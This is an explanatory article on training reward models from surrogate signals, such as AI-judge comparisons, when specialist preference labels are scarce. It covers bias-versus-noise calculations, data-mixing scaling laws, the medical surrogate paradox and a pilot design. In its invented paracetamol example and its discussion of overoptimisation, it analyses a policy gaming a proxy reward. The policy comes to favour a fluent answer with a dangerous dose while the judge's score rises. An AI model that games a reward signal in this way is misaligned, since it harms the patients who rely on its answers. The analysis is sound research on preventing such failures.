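# Choosing surrogate training signals for reward models when preference feedback is scarce

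## Reward models, target labels and surrogate signals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. They collect many such picks, fit the network to them, and use its scores to train a language model, choose among several draft answers, or filter training data. Training a language model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

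Human comparisons are the expensive part of training a reward model. When any careful reader can judge the answers, developers can buy comparisons in bulk. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard one, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). When only a specialist can judge the answers, developers may have just a few hundred comparisons. They then train the reward model on a more plentiful signal and hope that its scores still agree with the specialist's judgments.

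In an invented example, a hospital group wants a reward model to score answers to patients' questions about medication. Its pharmacists have compared 600 pairs of answers. The developers use 400 of these comparisons for training and hold out the other 200 for testing. They also have 60,000 comparisons by an AI judge, a language model that they prompt to pick the better of two answers.

### From preference pairs to a score

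Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the labeller chose. In one of the invented pairs, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A contains a warning about bleeding and advice to ask a pharmacist first. Answer B is friendlier and shorter but has no warning. The labeller, a pharmacist, picks A.

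To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

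If the network gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the predicted chance that the pharmacist picks A is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

For the warfarin pair the loss is 0.31. Had the pharmacist picked B, the loss would be 1.31, and a much stronger update would push the two scores towards each other. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers normally make the network from a pretrained language model by replacing its word-predicting output layer with a linear layer that has a single output. Lambert notes that one pass over the data is common practice, since more passes tend to overfit.

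Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the warfarin question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The shift can also differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 1.5 on a question about insulin. This partly helps developers who are short of specialist labels. If a labeller marks every answer about opioids two points too low, the error cancels out when developers compare answers within each prompt. Labelling errors do harm only when they favour one answer over another to the same question.

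Comparisons determine the gaps between scores only for answers that they link. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A reward model, however, is a single network that has to score every prompt and answer, including ones that appear in no comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives this as a reason why the older theorems do not carry over directly. With 400 answer pairs judged by pharmacists, the score of a new answer probably depends more on the pretrained network and any other data the developers added than on the pharmacists' judgments.

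### Training a policy on the reward

In this literature a language model is a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that already follows instructions, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

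The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree.

For a single prompt the problem has an exact solution. Zhao adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative to zero, which gives $r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\big)+\lambda=0$. Solving for $\pi$,

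$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A prompt-dependent shift of the reward cancels here too, so equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible answer, and developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning instead. Rafailov and colleagues found another way round: they rearrange the formula and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Their method still learns from the same labels, so it inherits whatever is wrong with them.

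What $\beta$ does is easiest to see from the ratio of two answers, where $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the careful warfarin answer 20% of the time and the careless one 80%, and leave all other answers aside. The chance of the careful answer after training is then:

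| $\beta$ | Reward favours A by 1 | Reward favours B by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.5% |

The right-hand column shows what happens if the labels behind the reward model were wrong about this kind of answer. An error of size $e$ in the reward gap moves the log-odds by $e/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ limits both the damage from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one, while a small $\beta$ amplifies both. Rafailov and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. If training pushes the policy past that region, the learned reward can keep rising while the quality people care about falls, which is called overoptimisation.

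### The target criterion

The target criterion is the judgment the developers want the reward model to reproduce. In the medication example, it is the preference a pharmacist would reach after carefully reading both answers with the interaction tables at hand. Target labels are data produced by applying this criterion directly.

A pharmacist's click is not always a target label, because a tired labeller may pick the longer answer or the one on the left, and the record looks the same as any other. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that comparisons alone cannot correct for this. In its model, the log-odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ are $\ell_{ij}=a_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij}$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the considered values of the answers, the attention weight $a_{ij}\ge 0$ is how far the labeller took those values into account, and the default $\eta_{ij}$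 represents what the labeller would pick without thinking. Any values and attention weights fit the data perfectly if $\eta_{ij}$ is set to $\ell_{ij}-a_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$. A larger network or more clicks of the same kind therefore cannot identify the considered values without some outside restriction on the defaults or the attention. For the hospital group, that means giving labellers enough time and the reference texts, and randomising the order of answers. Otherwise, the 600 comparisons may themselves be a surrogate signal for the judgment the group wanted.

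### Why specialists' labels are scarce

Preference data is expensive even when it needs no licence to produce. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about 500,000 dollars over six weeks, and he expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches. Comparisons are most useful for training when the answers come from the current family of models, so a set that specialists labelled for last year's model is worth less for this year's.

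In medicine, the clinicians qualified to judge answers are busy with patients, and judging an answer may require redoing the clinical work behind it. For the experiments in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), which used the clinical calculation benchmark *MedCalc-Bench*, physicians computed the answers to 50 test items. A recomputation pipeline labeled the 4,593 training items, and physicians audited part of a further 887 held-out test items. Dangerous mistakes are also rare in ordinary samples of answers, so they may decide only a handful of a few hundred comparisons.

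Law has the further difficulty that an answer that is right in one jurisdiction can be wrong in another, so only some lawyers are qualified to label each question. The most useful questions also often contain client facts that nobody is allowed to share with a labeller. In education, a teacher can quickly tell whether an explanation is clear. But if the criterion is whether the pupil can solve the next problem alone, the label arrives days or weeks later, and each pupil supplies very few labels.

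More preference data from elsewhere does not solve this. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that only around 5.5% of the preference data from Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of anonymous models, is labeled "expert". Its expert set had 3,000 comparisons for use as the target and 547 for testing. That is several times what the hypothetical hospital group has, but still small compared with the general data.

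### What counts as a surrogate signal

A surrogate signal is any label, score or objective that developers use to train the reward model instead of, or alongside, target labels. The word "surrogate" also has two older uses in machine learning that are unrelated to the choice of labels.

One kind of surrogate is a loss function. Developers would like to minimise the 0–1 error, which is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. But a tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves every order unchanged, which gives no gradient to follow, so they minimise the smooth logistic loss instead, as a "surrogate loss". *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) treats the logistic loss as one option among many, since any increasing function of the reward gap can serve as the quantity to maximise, and the pharmacist's choices are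 the same whichever function is used.

The other use of "surrogate" is in policy training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, improves a policy using answers produced by a slightly older version of it. PPO weights these answers by the ratio of their new to old probabilities and clips that ratio near one. The resulting "clipped surrogate objective" stands in for the policy's true expected reward and, according to Zhao, is meant to limit the size of each update. This objective takes the reward model's scores as given, regardless of who supplied the labels.

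Surrogate signals proper can differ from the target in the form of the answer, the quantity scored, the labeller, or the data and objective.

The smallest change is to ask the same specialist for a different kind of feedback. The pharmacists could rate each answer from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two. Ratings can be turned back into pairs, as Lambert describes for the UltraFeedback dataset, where the highest-rated answer to a prompt was paired with a random lower-rated one. But one pharmacist may give a 4 where another would give a 3, a problem that choosing directly between two answers avoids.

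Scoring another quantity is a larger step. For example, the pharmacists, or a program, could check only whether the stated dose is correct. Such a score is narrower than a preference, but it makes clear which aspect of the answer was judged. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label doesn't show which dimensions of quality decided the choice or how much each counted. In Zhao's medical example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that lacks a critical caveat, but the label doesn't show how much brevity the rater would have traded for caution. A component score supplies only part of this information, and the omission carries a risk. According to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, reward models for reasoning that learn only whether the final answer is correct can pass solutions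 that reached it by faulty steps.

Much recent work changes who or what labels the preference pairs. According to Zhong and colleagues, the 2022 study that introduced AI feedback had people label helpfulness and a language model label harmlessness. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used programs to relabel 20,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost in model calls. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored 3.6 to 4.1 points higher on the public benchmark RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels. However, this comparison is between two surrogates and includes no specialist's judgment.

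Finally, the developers can take their comparisons from another dataset. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including SHP, which contains 385,000 preferences over human-written replies to questions in 18 subject areas, derived from votes on Reddit. The people, the questions and the motive for choosing all differ from the hospital's. Few forum pairs will contrast a correct dose with a confident wrong one, so the reward model will have little data from which to learn that difference. A different training objective, such as predicting the text of leaflets that pharmacists wrote, also falls into this category.

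Real surrogates often combine these changes. UltraFeedback changes both the form of the answer and the labeller, since it uses ratings from GPT-4. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) trained a biomedical AI judge on about 27,000 synthetic preference pairs and held out about 3,000 more. Agreement with the held-out pairs measures how well the judge learned to reproduce the labels of the pipeline that made them, but a clinician might still disagree with both the judge and the labels.

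The hospital group's 60,000 comparisons have the same form as the pharmacists', and the only declared difference is the labeller. It is hard to tell from a raw agreement rate how much that difference matters. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, an AI judge relabelled pairs that people had already compared and matched the human choice 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise, because people also disagree with one another about close answers, and noise averages out as labels accumulate. The rest is bias, the systematic difference between surrogate and target that more surrogate data does not remove. If the hospital's judge favours friendly answers without warnings, collecting more of its comparisons will repeat that bias, and the group can detect it only by using the pharmacists' 600 comparisons.

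## Estimating whether a surrogate is worth using

A surrogate signal lowers noise and adds bias. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how large the bias is and how many target labels the developers already have. The calculation is short for a single average.

### Bias against noise in one average

Suppose the hospital group wants to estimate $\theta$, the average amount by which pharmacists prefer answers with a warning to answers without one. Each pharmacist's label equals $\theta$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Each label from the AI judge equals $\theta+b$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, where $b$ is the judge's bias. The average of $m$ such labels has an expected squared error of $b^2+\tau^2/m$, and collecting more labels shrinks only the second term.

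The two averages are equally good when

$$|b|=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

With $n=400$, $m=60{,}000$ and both variances equal to 1, the break-even bias is just under 0.05, a twentieth of the standard deviation of a single label. If the labels are yes-or-no choices that split roughly evenly, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the break-even bias is about 2.5 percentage points. Even with 150 times as many labels, the judge is worth using only if its bias is this small.

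The group can also combine the two averages, with weight $w$ on the judge's and $1-w$ on the pharmacists'. If the samples are independent, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+w^2\Big(b^2+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\Big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+b^2+\tau^2/m}.$$

At the break-even bias $w^*$ is one half, and the mixture has half the error of either average alone. More generally, the best mixture is as accurate as the pharmacists' average would be with $\sigma^2/(b^2+\tau^2/m)$ extra labels. That number is a convenient price for a surrogate:

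| Bias $b$ | Best weight on the judge | Error, relative to 400 target labels alone | Target labels the surrogate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.7% | 60,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 14% | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% | 397 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 80% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 94% | 25 |

The judge's labels are worth at most $\sigma^2/b^2$ target labels, no matter how many it produces. At a bias of 0.1 this limit is 100, and a few thousand judge labels come close to it.

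All this assumes that the group knows $b$, which it doesn't. It can estimate $b$ by subtracting the pharmacists' average from the judge's, but the standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{1/400+1/60{,}000}$, or 0.05, the same size as the break-even bias. The two match because both come almost entirely from $\sigma^2/n$. So when the surrogate's bias is near the break-even point, there are always too few target labels to show whether it is above or below it.

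Setting the surrogate's weight too low is safer than setting it too high. Comparing the mixture's error with $\sigma^2/n$ shows that the mixture beats the pharmacists alone for any weight between zero and $2w^*$, so a weight below the best value $w^*$ only reduces the gain, but a weight above $2w^*$ makes the error larger than with no surrogate. If the group assumes a bias of 0.05 and weights the two averages equally, a true bias of 0.1 makes the error 25% larger than with no surrogate, and a true bias of 0.2 makes it more than four times as large. Developers can also estimate an unknown bias and subtract it, though this again uses up target labels.

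### Mixing real and surrogate data in training

A reward model has millions of parameters to estimate, and nobody can average them by hand. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study the natural extension, which is to weight the two datasets in the training loss. With $\ell$ as the loss on one example, training minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\text{target example }i)+\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\text{surrogate example }j)$$

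plus an optional penalty on large parameters. The weight $\alpha$ belongs to the surrogate dataset as a whole. For the average of the last section, the best $\alpha$ is exactly $w^*$.

Pooling the two datasets gives every example equal weight, which is often a bad choice. It sets $\alpha=m/(n+m)$, which is 0.993 for the hospital group. At a bias of 0.1, the pooled average has about four times the error of the pharmacists' 400 labels alone, whereas $\alpha=0.2$ would have given an error a fifth lower than those labels alone. As $m$ grows, the pooled model's error approaches that of a model trained only on surrogate data.

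Jain and colleagues' more surprising result is that optimally weighted surrogate data lowers the expected error in this averaging problem however far the surrogate is from the target. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. Someone estimating three or more averages at once, with Gaussian noise, can lower the total expected squared error by moving all the estimates towards an arbitrary point, by an amount calculated from the data. This works whatever the true averages are, but it isn't guaranteed for one or two averages, or for each estimate individually. If the group estimates pharmacists' preferences for dosing, storage and drug interactions together, the total error can fall while the estimate for interactions gets worse.

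For trained models the paper proposes a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the amounts of data. Let $T_n$ be the excess error, above the lowest achievable, of a model trained on $n$ target examples alone. Let $S_m$ be the excess error on the target task after training on $m$ surrogate examples alone, and $S_\infty$ its limit with unlimited surrogate data. Then

$$\text{excess error}\;\approx\;\alpha^2 S_\infty+\Big[\alpha^2\,(S_m-S_\infty)^{1/\kappa}+(1-\alpha)^2\,T_n^{1/\kappa}\Big]^{\kappa},$$

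where $\kappa$ describes how quickly error falls as data accumulate. With $\kappa=1$ and $S_\infty=b^2$, this is the formula for the average again. To use it, developers train a few models on target data alone and a few on surrogate data alone, fit the two curves, and find the best $\alpha$ and a sensible $m$ on paper before they buy the full surrogate dataset.

Jain and colleagues tested the law on several pairs of datasets. With IMDB film reviews as the target, they used Rotten Tomatoes reviews or book reviews as the surrogate. They also paired two sets of labelled photographs with no images or categories in common. In a cancer dataset, 3,580 female patients were the target and 3,640 male patients were the surrogate. The law predicted the error of most mixtures well, and in the film-review experiments a well-chosen weight gave lower error than training on either source alone.

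Two details limit what a team with 400 labels can take from this. First, the validation split available for choosing $\alpha$ on the film reviews held 10,000 labelled target examples. If the hospital group set aside 100 comparisons for this, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Comparing several weights on the same 100 pairs is somewhat less noisy, but probably still too noisy to separate a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.4. Second, none of the experiments used preference data.

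In one simulation, the surrogate's true parameters were at right angles to the target's, so the surrogate held no useful information about them, but adding it still lowered the error. It acted as a regulariser, steadying a noisy estimate by pulling it towards a fixed point, and the simulation had almost no other regularisation. A developer who sees test error fall after adding surrogate data should therefore check whether ordinary regularisation, tuned on the same target labels, would have reduced it as much.

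### When a proxy improves a policy faster than the true reward

So far the surrogate's only advantage has been that its labels are plentiful, but it can also separate answers more sharply. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) works out how much this helps when a policy is trained by rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. In this common method, developers draw answers from the current policy, keep those that count as successes, and train the policy to imitate them.

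Treat a complete answer $a$ as one action. The current policy gives it with probability $\pi_0(a)$, and it then succeeds with probability $Q(a)$. Let $V$ be the average success rate and $A(a)=Q(a)-V$ the advantage of the answer over that average. By Bayes' rule, a policy that perfectly imitates the successes gives the answer with probability

$$\pi_+(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{V}=\pi_0(a)\Big(1+\frac{A(a)}{V}\Big).$$

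Averaging $A$ over this new policy gives the improvement in the success rate, $\mathrm{Var}(A)/V$. If a proxy decides which answers count as successes, with its own advantage $\tilde A$ and average $\tilde V$, the improvement in true success is $\mathrm{Cov}(A,\tilde A)/\tilde V$ instead. Russo defines the action-influence $\mathcal I$ as the squared coefficient of variation of the success probability:

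$$\mathcal I=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(a)}{\text{mean of }Q(a)}\right)^2,$$

with both taken over answers from the current policy. It is zero when every answer has the same chance of success. Dividing the proxy's improvement by the true reward's improvement gives

$$\frac{\text{gain from imitating proxy successes}}{\text{gain from imitating true successes}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}}{\mathcal I}}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A).$$

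If a proxy's advantages have a correlation of 0.6 with the true advantages, and the proxy has four times the true reward's action-influence, it gives $\sqrt4\times0.6=1.2$ times the true reward's gain. With only twice the action-influence, the ratio is $\sqrt2\times0.6\approx0.85$, so the true reward is the better choice.

When a proxy has more influence, it is often because it is stricter. Suppose the policy gives a careful and a careless answer equally often, and the pharmacists would accept the careful one 95% of the time and the careless one 85%. Imitating accepted answers raises the share of careful answers only from 50% to 53%, because the pharmacists accept nearly everything. Suppose a stricter checklist passes 30% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones. Imitating the answers that pass raises the careful share to 75%, and the gain in pharmacists' acceptance is nine times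 as large.

However, a success threshold can be too strict. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, of which 99 give widely varying rewards that average 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes works much better than using the reward itself, because the reliable option clears the threshold and the others mostly don't. When the threshold rises further, only lucky draws from the variable options clear it, so the correlation turns negative and the policy gets worse.

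The proposition concerns policy improvement, not the number of labels needed to fit a reward model. It assumes that the policy imitates the successes exactly, with no error from finite data. When the actions are single words in a longer answer, the ratio compares the gains from one step only. The correlation also applies only to answers that the current policy gives.

### A positive correlation and a worse policy

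Suppose the policy can give three answers to a question about a child's dose of paracetamol. Answer A is curt and useless, and B is careful and correct. C is warm and fluent but states a dangerous dose, and the AI judge ranks it first.

| Answer | Probability under the current policy | Target value | Surrogate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | −1 | 2 |

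The mean is 0.425 for the target and 0.575 for the surrogate. Their covariance is 0.131 and each has a variance of 0.344, so their correlation is about 0.38. But a policy that maximises the surrogate always gives answer C, the worst of the three.

The damage arrives gradually. Let the chance that an answer counts as a success be half its surrogate value, and apply Russo's imitation step again and again:

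| Rounds of imitation | Probability of C | Mean surrogate value | Mean target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.30 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 46% | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.25 |

The positive correlation guarantees that the first round improves the answers, which it does by eliminating A. The correlation between the remaining two, B and C, is −1, so every further round makes the answers worse while the surrogate keeps rising. Training with a KL penalty follows a similar path, with the mean target value falling from 0.46 at $\beta=2$ to 0.12 at $\beta=0.5$ and −0.70 at $\beta=0.25$. The correlation of 0.38 was correct for the policy on which the developers measured it, but they would have had to measure it again after one round.

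### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers faced this problem decades earlier, because they often can't wait for the outcome they care about. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known case. Patients with more ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved a drug that reduced these arrhythmias. Follow-up trials then found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

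Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the phenomenon the surrogate paradox. In the paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, notes that this can occur even when surrogate and outcome are strongly correlated. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it remains possible even when the surrogate has a positive average causal effect on the outcome. The paracetamol example is a case of the paradox if the treatment is all four rounds of imitation together and the outcome is the pharmacists' judgment. Under the starting policy, a higher surrogate value goes with a higher target value, but the treatment raises the mean surrogate value from 0.58 to 1.63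 and lowers the mean target value from 0.43 to −0.25.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gives the standard definition of a valid surrogate: a test for any effect of treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate must help predict the true endpoint, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about that endpoint. For a reward model, this means that the pharmacists should find answers with the same judge score equally good on average, whichever policy produced them. This requirement would fail if a new policy learned a confident tone that the judge overrates, because its answers would be worse than the old policy's at the same score.

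This is a strict requirement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Yet it is not strict enough for a developer's purpose. The paracetamol example meets it, because a surrogate value of 0, 1 or 2 identifies the answer completely and knowing the policy adds nothing. Prentice asked only whether the surrogate reveals that the treatment has some effect, and a developer also needs to know the direction of that effect.

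*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- A higher surrogate value always goes with a better distribution of outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least nowhere downwards.
- At any given surrogate value, the treated group does at least as well as the untreated one.

Answer C violates the first condition because the outcome falls as the surrogate rises from 1 to 2. The over-confident policy violates the last condition. The arrhythmia drug presumably did too, by harming patients in some way that a count of arrhythmias doesn't measure.

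A surrogate can also be valid for one change and useless for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a judge that correctly ranks two prompts for the same model may fail when developers optimise a policy against its scores.

A surrogate that meets every condition in one study may not meet them in the next. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider a Study A that measured both surrogate and outcome, and a Study B that measured only the surrogate, so researchers can check the conditions only in Study A. They ask how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change before the treatment in Study B did harm. They generate many curves near the one fitted in Study A, apply each to the surrogate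 values from Study B, and count how often the predicted effect is negative.

Developers can do a rough version of this by hand. Suppose the relation between judge scores and pharmacist ratings, fitted on the old policy's answers, predicts that training will raise the pharmacists' average rating by 0.3 points. If the pharmacists would rate the new answers 0.3 points lower than old answers with the same judge score, training would not raise the average rating at all. When a shift of that size seems plausible, developers need pharmacist labels on the new answers before they rely on the judge.

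### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Technology companies have the same problem with much more data. They test product changes on some of their users to learn the effect on a "north star" metric such as long-term retention. Because that metric moves slowly and noisily, they use a proxy such as weekly engagement. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) treats the choice as a trade-off between the proxy's sensitivity in short experiments and its correlation with the north star, and searches for proxies that can't improve on one without losing on the other. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a score that rewards a proxy for detecting significant effects, but only when they go in the same direction as the north star's.

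These two properties resemble Russo's influence and correlation. The same warning applies to a proxy that is sensitive but wrong, because it produces high-confidence results in every experiment.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) bases each decision on a weighted mixture of the two estimated effects and learns the weight from how the effects varied together in past experiments. In its simulations, the mixture led to significantly better decisions than either metric did alone. This is the earlier calculation of $w^*$ in another setting, except that the company can check whether the two metrics moved together across many past product changes. To do the same for a reward model, a team would need a long list of policy changes, each with target labels from before and after. Few teams that lack enough specialists will have such a list, and the hospital group has none.

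### A double-labelled pilot

Before it trains anything, the group can still learn a good deal by comparing the pharmacists' and the AI judge's labels on the same pairs. It already has the pharmacists' choices on its 400 training pairs, so it only needs to run the judge on those, which costs almost nothing. It leaves the 200 test pairs out of this comparison. The judge's 60,000 comparisons may cover a different mix of questions, so if the group used those instead, a difference between the two labellers' averages could come from the questions rather than the labellers.

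To measure bias, the group needs a direction in which the judge might err. It could mark the more cautious answer in each pair and compare how often the pharmacists and the judge pick it. The difference between the two shares is the estimated bias, $\hat b$. If they disagree on a fraction $d$ of $k$ pairs, its standard error is $\sqrt{(d-\hat b^2)/k}$. In this invented pilot they disagree on 24 of the interaction pairs, 40 of the dosing pairs and 24 of the routine ones:

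| Type of question | Pairs | Pharmacists pick the cautious answer | Judge picks it | Estimated bias in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 100 | 90% | 72% | −18 (−27 to −9) |
| Dosing | 200 | 60% | 61% | +1 (−5 to +7) |
| Routine questions | 100 | 30% | 46% | +16 (+7 to +25) |
| All | 400 | 60% | 60% | 0 (−5 to +5) |

The judge's ratings are far too relaxed about interactions and too cautious about routine questions, but its overall bias is zero. A group that checked only the overall bias would probably use the judge for all three types. The raw agreement rate would not have revealed the problem either, since it is 76%, 80% and 76% for the three types.

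On interaction questions, the variance of a pharmacist's choice is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and the judge's squared bias is about 0.032. By the first calculation, the judge's labels are therefore worth about three pharmacist labels, no matter how many the judge produces. The pilot is less decisive for dosing. The judge's labels are worth about 50 pharmacist labels if the true bias is at the upper end of the interval, and thousands if it is near zero. It would be reasonable to give the judge a modest weight for dosing and leave it out for interactions unless the group can correct its bias.

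A pilot of this size can't settle marginal cases. The overall break-even bias was about 2.5 points, and the interval extends nearly 5 points either way. If the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the group would need about 1,400 double-labelled pairs to reduce the standard error to half the break-even bias, and with that many pharmacist labels it would have less need of a judge. The pilot can still detect large biases, which do the most harm. The group should choose the question types before it looks at the results, because among twenty types with no bias, on average one will have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

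Pairs from the current policy also contain few answers like C, the friendly one with the dangerous dose. The group can add some by drawing 16 answers to a question and giving a pharmacist the one the judge ranks highest. If C makes up 5% of the policy's answers and the judge ranks it above the others, it will come top in 56% of these sets of 16. A pharmacist who reads 50 top-ranked answers would then find the dangerous dose about 28 times, compared with two or three times in 50 answers drawn at random.

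## Conditions under which surrogate preferences provably save target labels

Even a badly biased surrogate labeller can be useful if its bias follows a simple rule, because a few target labels may be enough to learn the rule and correct for it. Similarly, anyone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it. The calculations so far left out this kind of correction and treated the bias as a permanent source of error.

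*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) states four conditions under which preference data allow this kind of correction. It proves that, under these conditions, a small trainable adapter turns the surrogate's policy into the target policy, so only the adapter has to learn from target labels.

### A student doctor and an experienced one

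In this setting, developers have a small set of $n^\dagger$ target comparisons and a much larger set of $\tilde n$ surrogate comparisons. Both groups of labellers see prompts from the same distribution and answers from the same reference policy, and both choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They differ only in their reward functions, $r^\dagger$ for the target and $\tilde r$ for the surrogate. The optimal policies for these rewards under the KL penalty are $\pi^\dagger$ and $\tilde\pi$, respectively. The developers want $\pi^\dagger$, but surrogate comparisons alone can only give them $\tilde\pi$, and pooling the two datasets gives a policy close to $\tilde\pi$.

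In the paper's example, an experienced doctor is the target and a student doctor is the surrogate. Two university students in their twenties describe a morning headache in slightly different words. A third patient, a 40-year-old teacher, has a fever, nausea and back pain. The student doctor blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a blood test. The doctors also disagree about the teacher.

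However, both doctors treat the two headache patients alike and the teacher differently. Someone with the student's prescriptions for thousands of patients could learn the groups from them, and would then need the experienced doctor only for each group's correct prescription.

### The four conditions

The condition of shared level sets makes this idea exact. A level set is a group of prompts for which a policy gives the same distribution over answers, and the two policies must have the same groups:

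$$\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_1)=\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_2)\iff\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)=\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_2).$$

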